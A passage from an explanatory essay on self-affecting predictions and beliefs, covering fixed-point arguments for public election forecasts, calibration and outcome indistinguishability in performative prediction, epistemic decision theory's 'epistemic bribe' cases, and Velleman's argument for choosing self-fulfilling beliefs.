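The proof works equally well for a vote share, which also lies between 0% and 100%. In Simon's setting, voters who read a poll may move towards the leading candidate (a *bandwagon effect*) or towards the trailing one (an *underdog effect*). To use invented numbers, suppose that 54% of voters would choose candidate A if nobody published a poll, and that a pollster knows this. Suppose too that there is a strong underdog effect. Each point by which the published figure P exceeds 50 costs A 1.5 points, and each point by which it falls short gains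 A 1.5 points, up to a limit of 20 points either way. Within that limit, A's share of the vote is

V = 54 − 1.5(P − 50).

If the pollster prints 54%, A gets 48% and loses, but if the pollster prints 48% instead, A gets 57%. Continuing to replace each forecast with the result it would produce gives 43.5%, then 63.75%, and then an endless alternation between 34% and 74%. This is Morgenstern's regress. Yet a forecast of 51.6% comes true, because a lead of 1.6 points reduces A's share by 2.4 points, and 54 − 2.4 = 51.6.

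A forecaster who knows the reaction function can calculate a self-consistent forecast and publish it at the first attempt, even if it is unstable and nobody could reach it by trial and error. Grunberg and Modigliani stressed this in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), a reply to Roger Buck, the philosopher who used the wheat example. Buck had thought their theorem depended on the successive corrections settling on a value, which they called a tempting mistake.

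Suppose a mild bandwagon effect gives A an extra half point for each point above 50 in the published forecast. If the pollster publishes the private figure of 54%, A gets 56%. To be accurate, the pollster has to publish 58%, and A then gets four points more than if nobody had published a poll. Real polls probably have much weaker effects. Westwood and colleagues found no effect of a published vote share in their voting game, and Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues report in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published findings conflict on how strong bandwagon and underdog effects are.

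If there are more than two possible outcomes, a forecast is a list of probabilities that add up to 1, and we can no longer look for the point where a curve crosses a single line. With three candidates, the possible forecasts form a triangle whose corners represent certain victory for each candidate. The reaction function sends each point of the triangle to a point in the same triangle. *Brouwer's fixed-point theorem* states that any continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself maps at least one point to itself. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.) The possible forecasts for any finite number of outcomes form such a set, so a continuous reaction function always has a self-consistent forecast.

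Grunberg and Modigliani claimed only that correct public prediction is possible if correct private prediction is. They did not claim that social forecasting is easy, and they wrote that the main difficulties "turn out to be those of private prediction". Rochberg (1967) quotes their conclusion in full in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*.

### Does the forecaster know enough?

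Public forecasting is still harder than private forecasting because the forecaster has to know more. In the mild bandwagon example, a private forecaster needs only the figure of 54%. A public forecaster also needs to know how strongly voters will react, which depends on how many of them believe the poll. If only half do, and the reaction is therefore half as strong, the accurate forecast falls from 58% to about 55.3%. A pollster who wrongly assumes that all voters believe the poll will publish 58%, and A will get 56%.

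Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects on these grounds that a correct public forecast may exist without any forecaster ever learning what it is. In his own model, the difficulty depends on how people respond to what they expect others to do. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers" do the same, like depositors in a bank run. If there are enough hermits, and people revise their expectations after each mistake, Palacio-Vera finds that a correct public forecast is possible even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe it. If nearly everyone is a tracker, the main obstacle is credibility. A forecast that everyone believed could then come true even if no correct private forecast was possible, because the forecast would determine what people did.

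### Whole voters and sudden jumps

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected to Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem because the theorem applies to continuous quantities, while votes come in whole numbers. He also doubted that mathematics alone could establish what is possible in society, and thought the proof unnecessary because experience already shows that published election forecasts can come true. Simon returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). The following year, the cosmologist John Barrow repeated the first objection in a letter to *The Times Higher Education Supplement*, writing that the theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

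Barrow is right that the theorem does not strictly apply, but the restriction to whole numbers causes little error by itself. Suppose a pollster forecasts the exact number of votes for A in an electorate of a million, and that raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than ten votes. A forecast of zero cannot be too high and a forecast of a million cannot be too low, so somewhere in that range the error must reach zero or change sign between two neighbouring forecasts. The error changes by at most 11 votes between neighbours, so one of the two forecasts is wrong by no more than five votes.

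Aubert's other objections have some force against anyone who takes the theorem as evidence about real voters. The theorem shows only that a correct forecast exists if voters' reaction has no jumps, and whether it has jumps must be settled by observation. Past successes do not make the theorem redundant, however. Most successful election forecasts named the right winner or came within a few points, which they could have done because voters ignored them, whereas Morgenstern's argument concerned forecasts that people react to.

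Large jumps are a much greater problem than whole numbers, and they are common when officials act on a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools in Wisconsin that offer extra help to students whose predicted probability of graduating falls below a threshold. Students just below the threshold are much more likely to graduate than those just above it, so a tiny change in the forecast can greatly change a student's chance of graduating.

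If the response to a forecast jumps at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) imagine officials who impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large Covid outbreak is above one half, and do nothing otherwise. In their simplified example, distancing always prevents the outbreak and inaction always allows it, so every forecast is wrong. The forecaster can instead make two forecasts, one for what will happen with distancing and one for what will happen without it. Both can be correct, but only because the forecast affects the outbreak solely through the officials' decision. If it also frightened people into staying at home, the number of cases without imposed distancing would again depend on the forecast.

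Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even if the economy is smooth and otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

### Choosing the forecast at random

Suppose an event has an 80% chance if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 20% chance otherwise. No published forecast can then be correct. A forecast of 80% makes the chance 20%, and a forecast of 20% makes it 80%. Every forecast is wrong by at least 30 percentage points.

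Now suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day and prints 49% if it lands heads and 51% if it lands tails. The public reacts to the number as before.

| Printed forecast | Share of days | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 50% | 80% |
| 51% | 50% | 20% |
| All days together | 100% | 50% |

The average forecast is 50%, and the event happens on half of all days. A test that groups all forecasts between 45% and 55% would therefore show no error, but a test that separates them would show that the 49% forecast is 31 points too low and the 51% forecast is 31 points too high. Anyone who noticed the pattern could predict much better than the forecaster by expecting the event whenever the forecast was 49%.

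Forecasters usually apply the stricter test, calibration. In *Calibrated Forecasts*, Hart (2022) defines a weather forecaster as *calibrated* if, for each forecast p, it rains in the long run on a proportion p of the days with that forecast. Hart proves that a forecaster who randomizes their forecasts can achieve this whatever the weather does, even if an opponent, the "rainmaker", tries to spoil the record. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could do it easily by announcing the known chance of rain each day. Since there is a good reply to each strategy the rainmaker might use, the *minimax theorem*, a basic result in game theory, implies that a single random strategy works against all of them. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the calibration error down to 1/N, so reducing it to ten percentage points takes at most a thousand days.

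This does not contradict the table, because Hart's rainmaker has to act before seeing the number the forecaster has drawn. The rainmaker may know the rule for drawing it, such as the coin toss, but the chance of rain on a given day cannot depend on how the coin lands. In the table, the outcome responds to the forecast actually drawn. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) calls a forecast "leaky" if it becomes public before the person who determines the event has acted. That person can make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%, which keeps the ordinary calibration error at 50 points or more forever. Most forecasts that influence events are leaky, since people must read a forecast before they can react to it.

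The same paper argues that ordinary calibration is too strict because it treats forecasts of 29.99% and 30.01% as entirely separate. *Smooth calibration* counts nearby forecasts together, giving less weight to those further apart. A forecaster can achieve it without randomness, even with leaky forecasts. In the 80/20 case, printing 49% and 51% on alternate days would do as well as tossing a coin. But smooth calibration allows this by ignoring the difference between 49% and 51%, which was the most useful information in this case.

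### Forecasts that no permitted test can fault

Simon and his contemporaries proved that correct forecasts exist but gave no practical method for finding one when the reaction function is unknown. Perdomo supplies a method that works even if that function has jumps. It relies on a standard of correctness that computer scientists call *outcome indistinguishability*.

A model might forecast each patient's risk of heart disease, and its forecasts might influence treatment and so change the risk. A test of the model is any calculation that takes a patient's recorded details, forecast and outcome and returns a number. For example, it might count cases of heart disease among smokers whose forecasts were close to 30%. The tester runs the calculation on the real outcomes and then on simulated ones, in which a patient with a forecast of 30% has exactly a 30% chance of developing heart disease. The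 forecasts are outcome indistinguishable if every test in an agreed collection gives the same average result both times, up to a small error. Forecasts can meet this standard even if they influenced the outcomes.

The outcome may depend on which forecast is drawn, as in the table, and the forecaster need not know how. The main restrictions are that the forecast cannot change details already on record, such as a patient's age, and that each test's result must vary continuously with the forecast. A test that treats 49% and 51% as unrelated can therefore be left out of the collection, which is why the method can succeed in the 80/20 case.

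One version of the method takes patients one at a time. For each new patient and every possible forecast p, it computes S(p), the sum of past errors for similar patients whose forecasts were near p. An error counts as positive if the forecast was too low.

- If S(1) is zero or positive, past forecasts near 100% have not been too high overall, and the method forecasts 100%.
- If S(0) is zero or negative, past forecasts near 0% have not been too low overall, and it forecasts 0%.
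- Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it must be zero somewhere in between, and the method forecasts that value.

This is Simon's 1954 argument, except that he needed the voters' reaction to be continuous. Here only S has to be continuous, and the forecaster can guarantee that by choosing how to weigh past cases. The forecaster looks for a balance in the record of past errors and doesn't need to find a point where the public's reaction matches the forecast.

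Whatever happens to the new patient, the error either offsets the accumulated errors or does not push them further in the same direction. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, use a similar principle, choosing each forecast so that the expected track record can only improve. As a result, the total error over n patients grows no faster than the square root of n, and the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Cutting the average error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many patients, the usual rate in statistics even when forecasts don't affect outcomes. The computing time is manageable if the tests are quick to run. To forecast for future patients, Perdomo's procedure randomly picks one of the rules it used along the way and applies it.

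### Correct but useless

A forecast can pass these tests without being informative. Perdomo illustrates this with an event whose chance is one point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast matches the chance it produces. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50% and a very slightly higher number passes every continuous test to any desired accuracy. The event then happens about half the time and the forecast is always about 50%, so the forecast gives no information about which days the event will happen.

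The average squared error of these forecasts is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. If the forecaster announced 0% instead, the event would have a 1% chance, and the average squared error would be 0.01. That forecast is always one percentage point too low, so a calibration test would reject it, although it predicts what happens almost perfectly. Announcing 100% would do equally well, with the event happening 99% of the time. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the problem also arises when a self-consistent forecast exists. Such a forecast may be perfectly accurate about the probabilities and still get a very poor score.

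Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer events and not just match them. That follows if the only aim is to reduce prediction error. But if the event is a patient's death, forecasts of 0% and 100% would be equally good by that measure if each came true.

The fixed-point argument leaves a similar choice open, even when the reaction is continuous and the forecaster knows it exactly. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one self-consistent forecast, but there can be several, as in the bank run, which had three, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an AI system for her start-up's chance of success, when 10%, 80% and 90% would each prove accurate once her investors had read the answer. Her question gives the system no basis for choosing among these numbers,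 but its choice affects what happens to her company. The newspaper that forecasts the bank run is in the same position, since a run becomes likely if it prints 90% and unlikely if it prints 10%.

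## What accuracy asks of a degree of belief that affects its own truth

An editor who has to print either 10% or 90% might hope that a more exact idea of accuracy would settle the choice. Philosophers have developed one, called *epistemic decision theory*. It ranks credences by their expected accuracy alone, much as ordinary decision theory ranks actions by their expected benefits. Its supporters hope to explain the rules of rational belief, including the rule that credences should obey the laws of probability, as good ways of being accurate.

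Epistemic decision theorists had mostly assumed that a person's credences, or degrees of belief, do not affect the facts. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves dropped this assumption and tested the theory on five imaginary cases: Promotion, Leap, Embezzlement, Arrogance and Imps. The cases do not require that people can choose their credences, since we can judge a belief irrational without supposing that anyone chose it.

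### The chance and the truth

In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence, and Alice cannot hide what she thinks. If her credence that she will get the promotion is q, her chance of getting it is 1 − q. In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Alice's only self-consistent credence is 50%, while every credence Bob could have is self-consistent. Confidence has much less effect in real life than in Leap. Bob's chance of success rises by exactly one percentage point for each point of credence, and the corresponding increases in Tenney and colleagues' experiments were far smaller.

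We might call a credence accurate if it matches the chance, as a credence of 50% in heads does for a fair coin. We might instead call it accurate if it is close to the truth-value, which is 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it does not. By the second standard, a credence of 50% is always off by 0.5.

The two standards normally agree about which credence is best. For a single proposition, the quadratic score of a credence q is −(1 − q)² if the proposition is true and −q² if it is false, so a perfect score is 0. (Doubling this and adding 1 gives the quadratic score used for the bank's forecaster, so both versions rank credences in the same order.) If the chance is c, the expected score is

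−(q − c)² − c(1 − c).

As with the bank's forecaster, people who cannot affect an event's chance do best when their degree of belief matches it, but people who can affect it may also gain accuracy by making the event more predictable.

Alice's expected score is −(1 − q)³ − q³, because her chance is 1 − q. Bob's credence always matches the chance, so only the second term remains and his expected score is −q(1 − q).

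| Credence | Alice's chance | Alice's expected score | Bob's chance | Bob's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | −1 | 0% | 0 |
| 25% | 75% | −0.44 | 25% | −0.19 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.25 | 50% | −0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | −0.44 | 75% | −0.19 |
| 100% | 0% | −1 | 100% | 0 |

Alice's best credence is 50% by both standards. The standards give different results for Bob, because every credence he could have matches the chance, but only 0% and 100% are certain to match the truth.

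Accuracy gives Bob no reason to prefer success to failure. If he is certain he will fall, he falls, and his belief is just as accurate as if he had been certain of success and landed safely. William James wrote of such cases in 1896: "doubt, and you shall again be right, for you shall perish." Anyone who thinks Bob ought to be confident is probably thinking of his safety.

The same is true of the bank. Of the three self-consistent forecasts, 60% has an expected score of −0.24, while 10% and 90% both have −0.09. Accuracy therefore gives the editor a reason to avoid 60%, but no reason to prefer a quiet week to a bank run.

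Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, argues that an uncertain credence can be rational even for someone in Bob's position. In Carr's example, a reliable yoga teacher tells a student that her chance of doing a handstand will equal her confidence that she can do it. The student may know from experience that she tends to stay unsure in such situations, which is good evidence that the result is open. The teacher's statement also favors neither success nor failure. It would be strange if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure, but nothing in between.

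Carr's example also creates a conflict between maximising expected accuracy and *conditionalization*, the standard rule for learning from evidence. The rule requires people who learn something to adopt the credences they previously had on the supposition that it was true. Suppose the student previously gave the handstand a 50% probability on the supposition that her teacher's claim was true. Once she learns that the claim is true, conditionalization requires a credence of 50%, but maximising expected accuracy requires 0% or 100%.

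### One falsehood for ten truths

A credence can also affect the truth of other propositions. In the case called Imps, Emily sees a child playing in front of her in a garden. Ten more children in a nearby summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is q, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − q/2. If she is certain that the child is there, each has a 50% chance of coming out. If she becomes certain, despite what she sees, that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out.

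Her opinions about the ten do not affect what they do, so she does best to match their chances.

| Credence in the child on the grass | Points lost on that child | Chance that each other child comes out | Expected loss on the ten | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 75% | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0% | 1 | 100% | 0 | 1 |

If Emily denies that there is a child in front of her, she loses one point, the most she can lose on a single proposition. Without the denial, each of the ten summerhouse children has a 50% chance of coming out, and she loses a quarter of a point on each. Her denial removes that uncertainty for all ten. With n children in the summerhouse, she loses 1 point with the denial and n/4 without it, so denial gives her a better score if there are more than four.

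No compromise does better. The total expected loss is

1 + (n/4 − 1)(2q − q²),

and 2q − q² rises steadily from 0 to 1 as q does. With three children in the summerhouse, Emily does best to believe her eyes completely. With exactly four, every credence has the same expected loss. With five or more, she does best to deny completely what she sees.

Greaves called this an "epistemic bribe", and most people think Emily would be irrational to take it. The standard of matching the chance supports this judgment, because the chance that the child is on the grass is 100% whatever Emily thinks.

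### When a belief is only a sign

The credence causes what follows in Promotion, Leap and Imps, but in the other two cases it is only a sign of something it cannot affect, as a patient's gloom can be a sign of severe illness.

In Embezzlement, Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has embezzled money. The colleague is very good at predicting Charlie's beliefs and has had access to some files that originally contained only truths. The more confident he expected Charlie to be of his guilt, the more likely he was to scramble the files, leaving each claim in them as likely to be false as true. Charlie has now read them. If the colleague predicts perfectly, each claim has a probability of 1 − q/2 when Charlie's credence in his guilt is q, as in Imps. But the files are already scrambled or intact, so Charlie cannot change them by doubting the colleague's guilt. The case has the same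 structure as Newcomb's problem, which Naito and Shirado used in their experiments on AI predictions.

In Arrogance, Dean wonders whether he is arrogant. People who think they are arrogant tend not to be, so Dean's having credence q that he is arrogant is evidence that the probability is really 1 − q. The numbers are the same as Alice's, but Dean's credence does not change his character.

Epistemic decision theory has several versions, which treat such signs differently. The *evidential* version rates each credence by how accurate it would probably be, given that the person has it. For Dean, that means rating a credence of 30% on the assumption that he is 70% likely to be arrogant. The *causal* version uses the person's present opinions about what each credence would cause, and ignores what having the credence would merely reveal. The *deliberational* version also counts only effects, but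 it requires people to take account of what their own leanings reveal, and to keep reconsidering until they reach a credence that still looks best when they know they have it.

| Case | Common intuition | Evidential | Causal | Deliberational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Leap | Disputed | 0% or 100% | 0% or 100% | 0% or 100% |
| Embezzlement | 100% in guilt, 50% in each claim | 0% in guilt, 100% in each claim | 100% in guilt, present estimate for each claim | 100% in guilt, 50% in each claim |
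| Arrogance | 50% | 50% | Unstable unless already at 50% | 50% |
| Imps | 100% in the child on the grass, 50% in each other child | 0% in the child on the grass, 100% in each other child | Same as evidential | Same as evidential |

The evidential version gives the wrong result in Embezzlement. If the files contain more than four claims, it favours denying the colleague's guilt, because if Charlie doubts it, the files he is reading are probably intact. The causal version avoids this mistake but is unstable in Arrogance. Suppose Dean thinks there is a 30% probability that he is arrogant. His opinion cannot change his character, so the causal calculation favours a credence of 30%. But noticing that he has this credence gives him evidence for 70%, and if he moves to 70%, he has evidence for 30% again. Only a credence of 50% is stable under this reflection, and the deliberational version settles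 on it.

The deliberational version therefore fits common intuition in every case except Imps and, perhaps, Leap. All three versions favour taking the bribe in Imps because Emily's denial causes the children to come out, so it doesn't matter how each version treats beliefs that are only signs of an outcome. Greaves concluded that no version of the theory matches intuition about Imps.

Perhaps we should give up the intuition instead. In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie compares the theory with moral theories that judge actions only by their consequences. Such theories are simple and give sensible answers in many ordinary cases, so it is hard to know whether their strange answers elsewhere are wrong or correct but surprising. Caie does not think epistemic bribes decisively refute the theory.

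### Counting every combination

In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) try to defend both the intuition and the theory. They argue that the bribe would make Emily less accurate, because the calculation leaves out most of her opinions. Eleven propositions about who is outside combine into 2,048 complete descriptions of the garden. If Emily's credences obey the laws of probability, she also has a credence in each description and in every statement built from them.

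Take the statement that the child on the grass and the first summerhouse child are either both outside or both not. If Emily refuses the bribe, the statement has a 50% chance of being true and she gives it a credence of 50%. If she takes the bribe, it is certainly true and she is certain that it is false. Joyce and Weatherson prove that, averaged over all such statements, her loss is about 0.25 if she refuses and 0.5 if she accepts. Accepting makes her certain of one complete description, which is false because it leaves out the child on the grass. Half of all the statements are true on her description and false on the correct one, or the reverse, and she is completely wrong about each of them. No credences that obey the laws of probability could be less accurate. Taking the bribe also makes her less accurate on average for any number of summerhouse children and under many other scoring rules.

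Joyce and Weatherson have a good reason, independent of Imps, for counting combinations. Suppose a forecaster is sure that one storm is coming, and gives it a 75% chance of arriving on Wednesday and a 25% chance of arriving on Thursday. A second forecaster gives every day a 0% chance of a storm. The storm arrives on Thursday. Scored one day at a time, the first forecaster loses 1.125 points and the second loses only 1, although only the first knew a storm was coming.

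But the reply does not work against smaller bribes, as Joyce and Weatherson acknowledge. In their example, one event has a 90% chance and another has a 50% chance. If a person raises her credence in the first to 91%, the second becomes certain. The change is expected to worsen her accuracy score on the first event by 0.0001 points and improve her score on the second by 0.25. The expected gain is still larger than the expected loss when every combination of the two events is scored.

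The reply also requires the combinations to have enough weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains that people may give more weight to the propositions that matter more to them. If Emily gives enough weight to where the ten children are, the bribe becomes worthwhile again. Joyce and Weatherson would answer that caring more about some propositions is only a practical reason for the trade, not an epistemic one.

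A stricter answer would forbid ever making one belief less accurate to make another more accurate. The philosopher Selim Berker holds that a belief's effect on the accuracy of other beliefs is irrelevant to its own epistemic standing. Joyce and Weatherson object that such a rule would prevent people from correcting ordinary mistakes. Suppose someone has a credence of 40% that it will rain and 40% that it will not. Exactly one of these propositions is true, so the average squared error is (0.6² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.26. Moving both credences to 50% reduces it to 0.25, although the credence in the false proposition becomes less accurate. The rule also would not apply to Leap, which involves only one proposition.

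### Accurate but incoherent

Joyce and Weatherson assume that Emily's credences are *coherent*, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. But a person who cares only about accuracy may do better with incoherent ones. Caie made this argument in 2013, and Carr illustrates it with a version of the handstand example in which the student succeeds if her credence in success is 50% or less, and fails if it is higher. Her best coherent credences are 50% in success and 50% in failure. She then succeeds and loses 0.25 points on each, or 0.5 in total. But her credence in failure does not affect whether she succeeds. If she lowers it to 0% and keeps her credence in success at 50%, she still succeeds and loses only 0.25, even though her credences add up to 50% instead of the 100% that coherence requires.

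The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mind-reader who rewards people for having incoherent credences. If a person has a credence of exactly 80% in a proposition and 10% in its negation, the mind-reader makes the proposition true. Otherwise, the mind-reader makes it false if their credence in it is above 50%, and true if not. The incoherent pair of credences loses 0.05 points for inaccuracy, while every coherent pair loses at least 0.5.

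Incoherence also lets Emily avoid Joyce and Weatherson's reply. The imps respond only to her credence that there is a child on the grass. She could set it to 0%, which brings the ten children out, and keep perfectly accurate credences in every other statement, including the statement that all eleven children are outside. She would be wrong about one statement out of an enormous number. This would be a bizarre state of mind, but someone who objects to it needs a reason other than inaccuracy.

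Supporters of the theory usually argue for coherence by proving that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever the facts are. The proof compares the two sets while holding the facts fixed, so it does not apply if adopting the coherent set would change the facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew accept that coherence may therefore not be required in such cases. They keep the link between rationality and accuracy by giving up coherence as a universal rule.

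Caie, too, takes seriously the possibility that rationality sometimes requires incoherence, just as it might require Emily to take the bribe. But Caie raises a further problem for the view that people should adopt whichever credences they expect to be most accurate. To follow this view, people must work out how accurate each available set of credences would be, and they may lack the concepts needed even to consider what adopting some sets would bring about. Caie argues that the view then permits every set, forbids every set, or doesn't settle which sets are permitted, even when some are plainly more reasonable than others.

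### The belief and the act of adopting it

In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein agree that Emily would become more accurate by taking the bribe, but deny that this would make her resulting beliefs rational. They distinguish a person's credences, which are good if they fit the world, from the act of adopting them, which is good if it changes the world in a desirable way.

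They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and he buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective records the margarine as butter, the mistake is in her notes. A detective who secretly swapped the margarine for butter would end up with accurate notes, but she would not be good at observing people.

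Konek and Levinstein judge Emily's credences by asking whether others would better fit the world as it is, given that she has the credences she does. Suppose she has taken the bribe and is certain that the ten summerhouse children will come out and that nobody is on the grass. She knows enough to see that all eleven children will be outside, so being certain of all eleven would fit the facts better. Her beliefs are therefore irrational. If she switched to the better-fitting credences, each summerhouse child's chance of coming out would drop to 50%, and her expected loss would rise from 1 point to 5. That is a reason not to switch, but it does not make her present beliefs fit the world.

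If she refuses the bribe, she gives 100% to the child on the grass and 50% to each of the others. These credences match the chances, so she has no reason to think different credences would fit better.

If Emily took the bribe, she would be certain that there is no child on the grass, so she would expect to be perfectly accurate if she judged by her own credences. Konek and Levinstein therefore require people who know the chances to estimate their accuracy from them, even if their credences disagree. This requirement gives the right answer for the original bribe, but they admit that it gives the wrong one if the imps reward Emily for misjudging the chances themselves.

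In these cases, their test in effect requires self-consistent credences. Alice must have a credence of 50%, while Bob may have any credence at all. If Alice's boss is certain to promote her when her credence is below 50% and certain not to otherwise, no credence passes the test, just as no forecast is correct when the public's response changes so abruptly that the outcome never matches the forecast. Konek and Levinstein accept that Alice would then be irrational whatever she believed. They compare her to someone facing two buttons rigged so that the one she prefers always pays less.

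Carr gives a reason to doubt that matching the chance is enough for rationality. Suppose a person's credence in some event makes the chance 50 percentage points higher or lower than the credence, except that a credence of 79% makes the chance 79%. Only 79% matches the chance it produces, but it seems odd to say that the evidence supports the event to exactly that degree.

Even so, the case for separating beliefs from acts is strong. Building the Large Hadron Collider gave physicists more accurate beliefs, and reading your sister's diary might do the same for you. But Konek and Levinstein point out that declining to do either would not make a person's beliefs irrational. They think the same is true of Emily if she declines the bribe. If accuracy were all she cared about, she would have a practical reason to take it, as someone might have a practical reason to believe in a partner's fidelity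 against the evidence.

### Is that still aiming at the truth?

Carr also thinks rational belief should fit the world rather than change it, which counts against taking the bribe. But Carr argues that anyone who holds this view can no longer explain rational belief as aiming at accuracy. Emily can be certain that refusing the bribe will leave her less accurate than she could have been, so refusing is a poor way to pursue accuracy.

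The difficulty arises because supporters of the theory usually calculate expected accuracy by rating each set of credences across all the possibilities, including those in which the person does not have those credences. Suppose the yoga student currently gives her handstand a 50% chance. On the usual calculation, certainty of success has an expected loss of 0.5, because there is a 50% probability that she will fail. But she knows that if she were certain of success, she would succeed and her loss would be zero. Carr concludes that the usual calculation does not measure how accurate a person should expect to be.

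The usual calculation also goes wrong for beliefs about one's own beliefs. Suppose there is a 50% chance that your credence in rain tomorrow is 30%. If you have that credence and are certain that you do, you are right. But the usual calculation also counts the possibility that you don't have it, so it gives certainty an expected loss of 0.5 and a credence of 50% an expected loss of only 0.25. Konek and Levinstein avoid this by assuming that people always know their own credences. Carr doubts that rationality requires such certainty, because psychologists might find that people are sometimes wrong about what they believe.

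Konek and Levinstein answer Carr's main objection with an analogy. Suppose you want to give your partner a present she wants, so you buy her socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. The present would match her desire perfectly, but you would have achieved the match in the wrong way. A good giver finds out what the partner already wants, even if this sometimes leads to a worse match. Similarly, a good believer fits her credences to the world rather than changing the world to suit them.

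The analogy explains what seems wrong with Emily's bribe, since the child is already on the grass for her to see. But it adds to the aim of accuracy the condition that a person achieve it in the right way. It also gives Bob little help. Emily can look at the grass and a giver can ask what the partner wants, but Bob's chance of making his leap isn't settled until he forms a belief about it, so he has nothing to fit that belief to.

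## May one choose which self-fulfilling belief to hold?

William James thought that a person in Bob's position may choose which belief to hold. James's climber has to leap to save her life, and she will be right whether she trusts herself or expects to fall. He concluded that she may believe whatever suits her needs. In *Another Argument against Uniqueness*, Raleigh recalls two milder cases from James: a suitor whose confidence helps him win the woman he loves, and train passengers who are more likely to defeat a gang of robbers if they believe they can.

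James was writing about belief in the ordinary, all-or-nothing sense, not about credences. In this sense, a person believes a claim, disbelieves it (believes it is false) or suspends judgement.

### Belief and its aim

Many philosophers would object that nobody can, or may, believe something because it suits them. They usually explain this by saying that belief aims at truth, a phrase that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* traces to Bernard Williams in 1973. The phrase is meant to distinguish belief from other states of mind. For example, you make a mistake if you believe that snow is black, but not if you only imagine it.

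On the *descriptive* reading, aiming at truth is part of how beliefs work. A person, or some process in the person's mind, keeps a belief only while it seems true, and a state of mind without that aim is not a belief. Similarly, putting your keys in a drawer counts as hiding them only if you intend to keep someone from finding them. On the *normative* reading, the aim is a rule that people should believe a claim only if it is true. People often break the rule, and their beliefs are then incorrect.

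Practical reasons seem to have no place on either reading. Suppose someone offers you a million dollars to believe that pigs can fly. The money has no bearing on whether they can, so if you believed it for the money, you would be forming the belief without regard to its truth. This is impossible if the descriptive reading is right and impermissible if the normative reading is right.

Some philosophers reject the thesis that belief aims at truth. *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* describes a gravely ill patient who believes that she will recover, partly because she wants to and partly because she thinks optimism will help. The paper argues that her belief aims at recovery, not truth. Evidence still limits what she may believe, since she could not rationally think that she had already recovered. But this limit does not make truth the aim of her belief, just as staying within the law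 on a walk does not make obeying the law the purpose of the walk.

Her recovery would make her belief true, but the paper argues that this is not enough for the belief to aim at truth. When philosophers say that belief aims at truth, they mean that a belief should match a reality that exists independently of it. The best-known argument for choosing one's self-fulfilling beliefs works only if we drop that condition.

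### Velleman's argument for freedom

The argument comes from David Velleman's *Epistemic Freedom* (1989). Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, examines it with the help of an eccentric millionaire who promises to give you a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire. Assume that you trust the promise and have no other prospect of wealth. The argument then goes as follows:

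1. If you believe that you will be a millionaire, you will be. If you believe that you won't, you won't.
2. You know this.
3. Belief aims only at truth, so you may form any belief that you know would be true once you had formed it.
4. You may therefore form either belief.
5. When you may form either of two beliefs, you may let practical reasons decide between them.
6. You may therefore believe that you will be a millionaire because you would like the money.

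The argument depends mostly on the claim that you may form any belief you know would be true. Velleman defends this claim by arguing that rules of evidence exist to help people reach the truth. People usually need evidence in advance to do that, but a rule against forming beliefs you know would be true does not help them. A self-fulfilling belief completes the evidence for itself, so Velleman describes the believer as "running toward" the evidence rather than ahead of it.

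Velleman was mainly interested in intentions, which he took to be self-fulfilling beliefs. On this view, your intention to go to the cinema tonight is a belief that you will go as a result of having that very belief. If you had instead believed that you would stay at home, you would have been right about that too. Velleman thought the future seems open to people making a decision because they could make any of several predictions and be right, even if the laws of nature have already settled what they will do. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* favours a different explanation, that people feel free partly because they can't tell from their evidence what they will decide.

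If intentions are beliefs, people choose among self-fulfilling beliefs many times a day, and for practical reasons. But many philosophers think intending to do something is different from believing you will do it, so the argument also has to work for cases like the millionaire's offer.

### One body of evidence, two opposite beliefs

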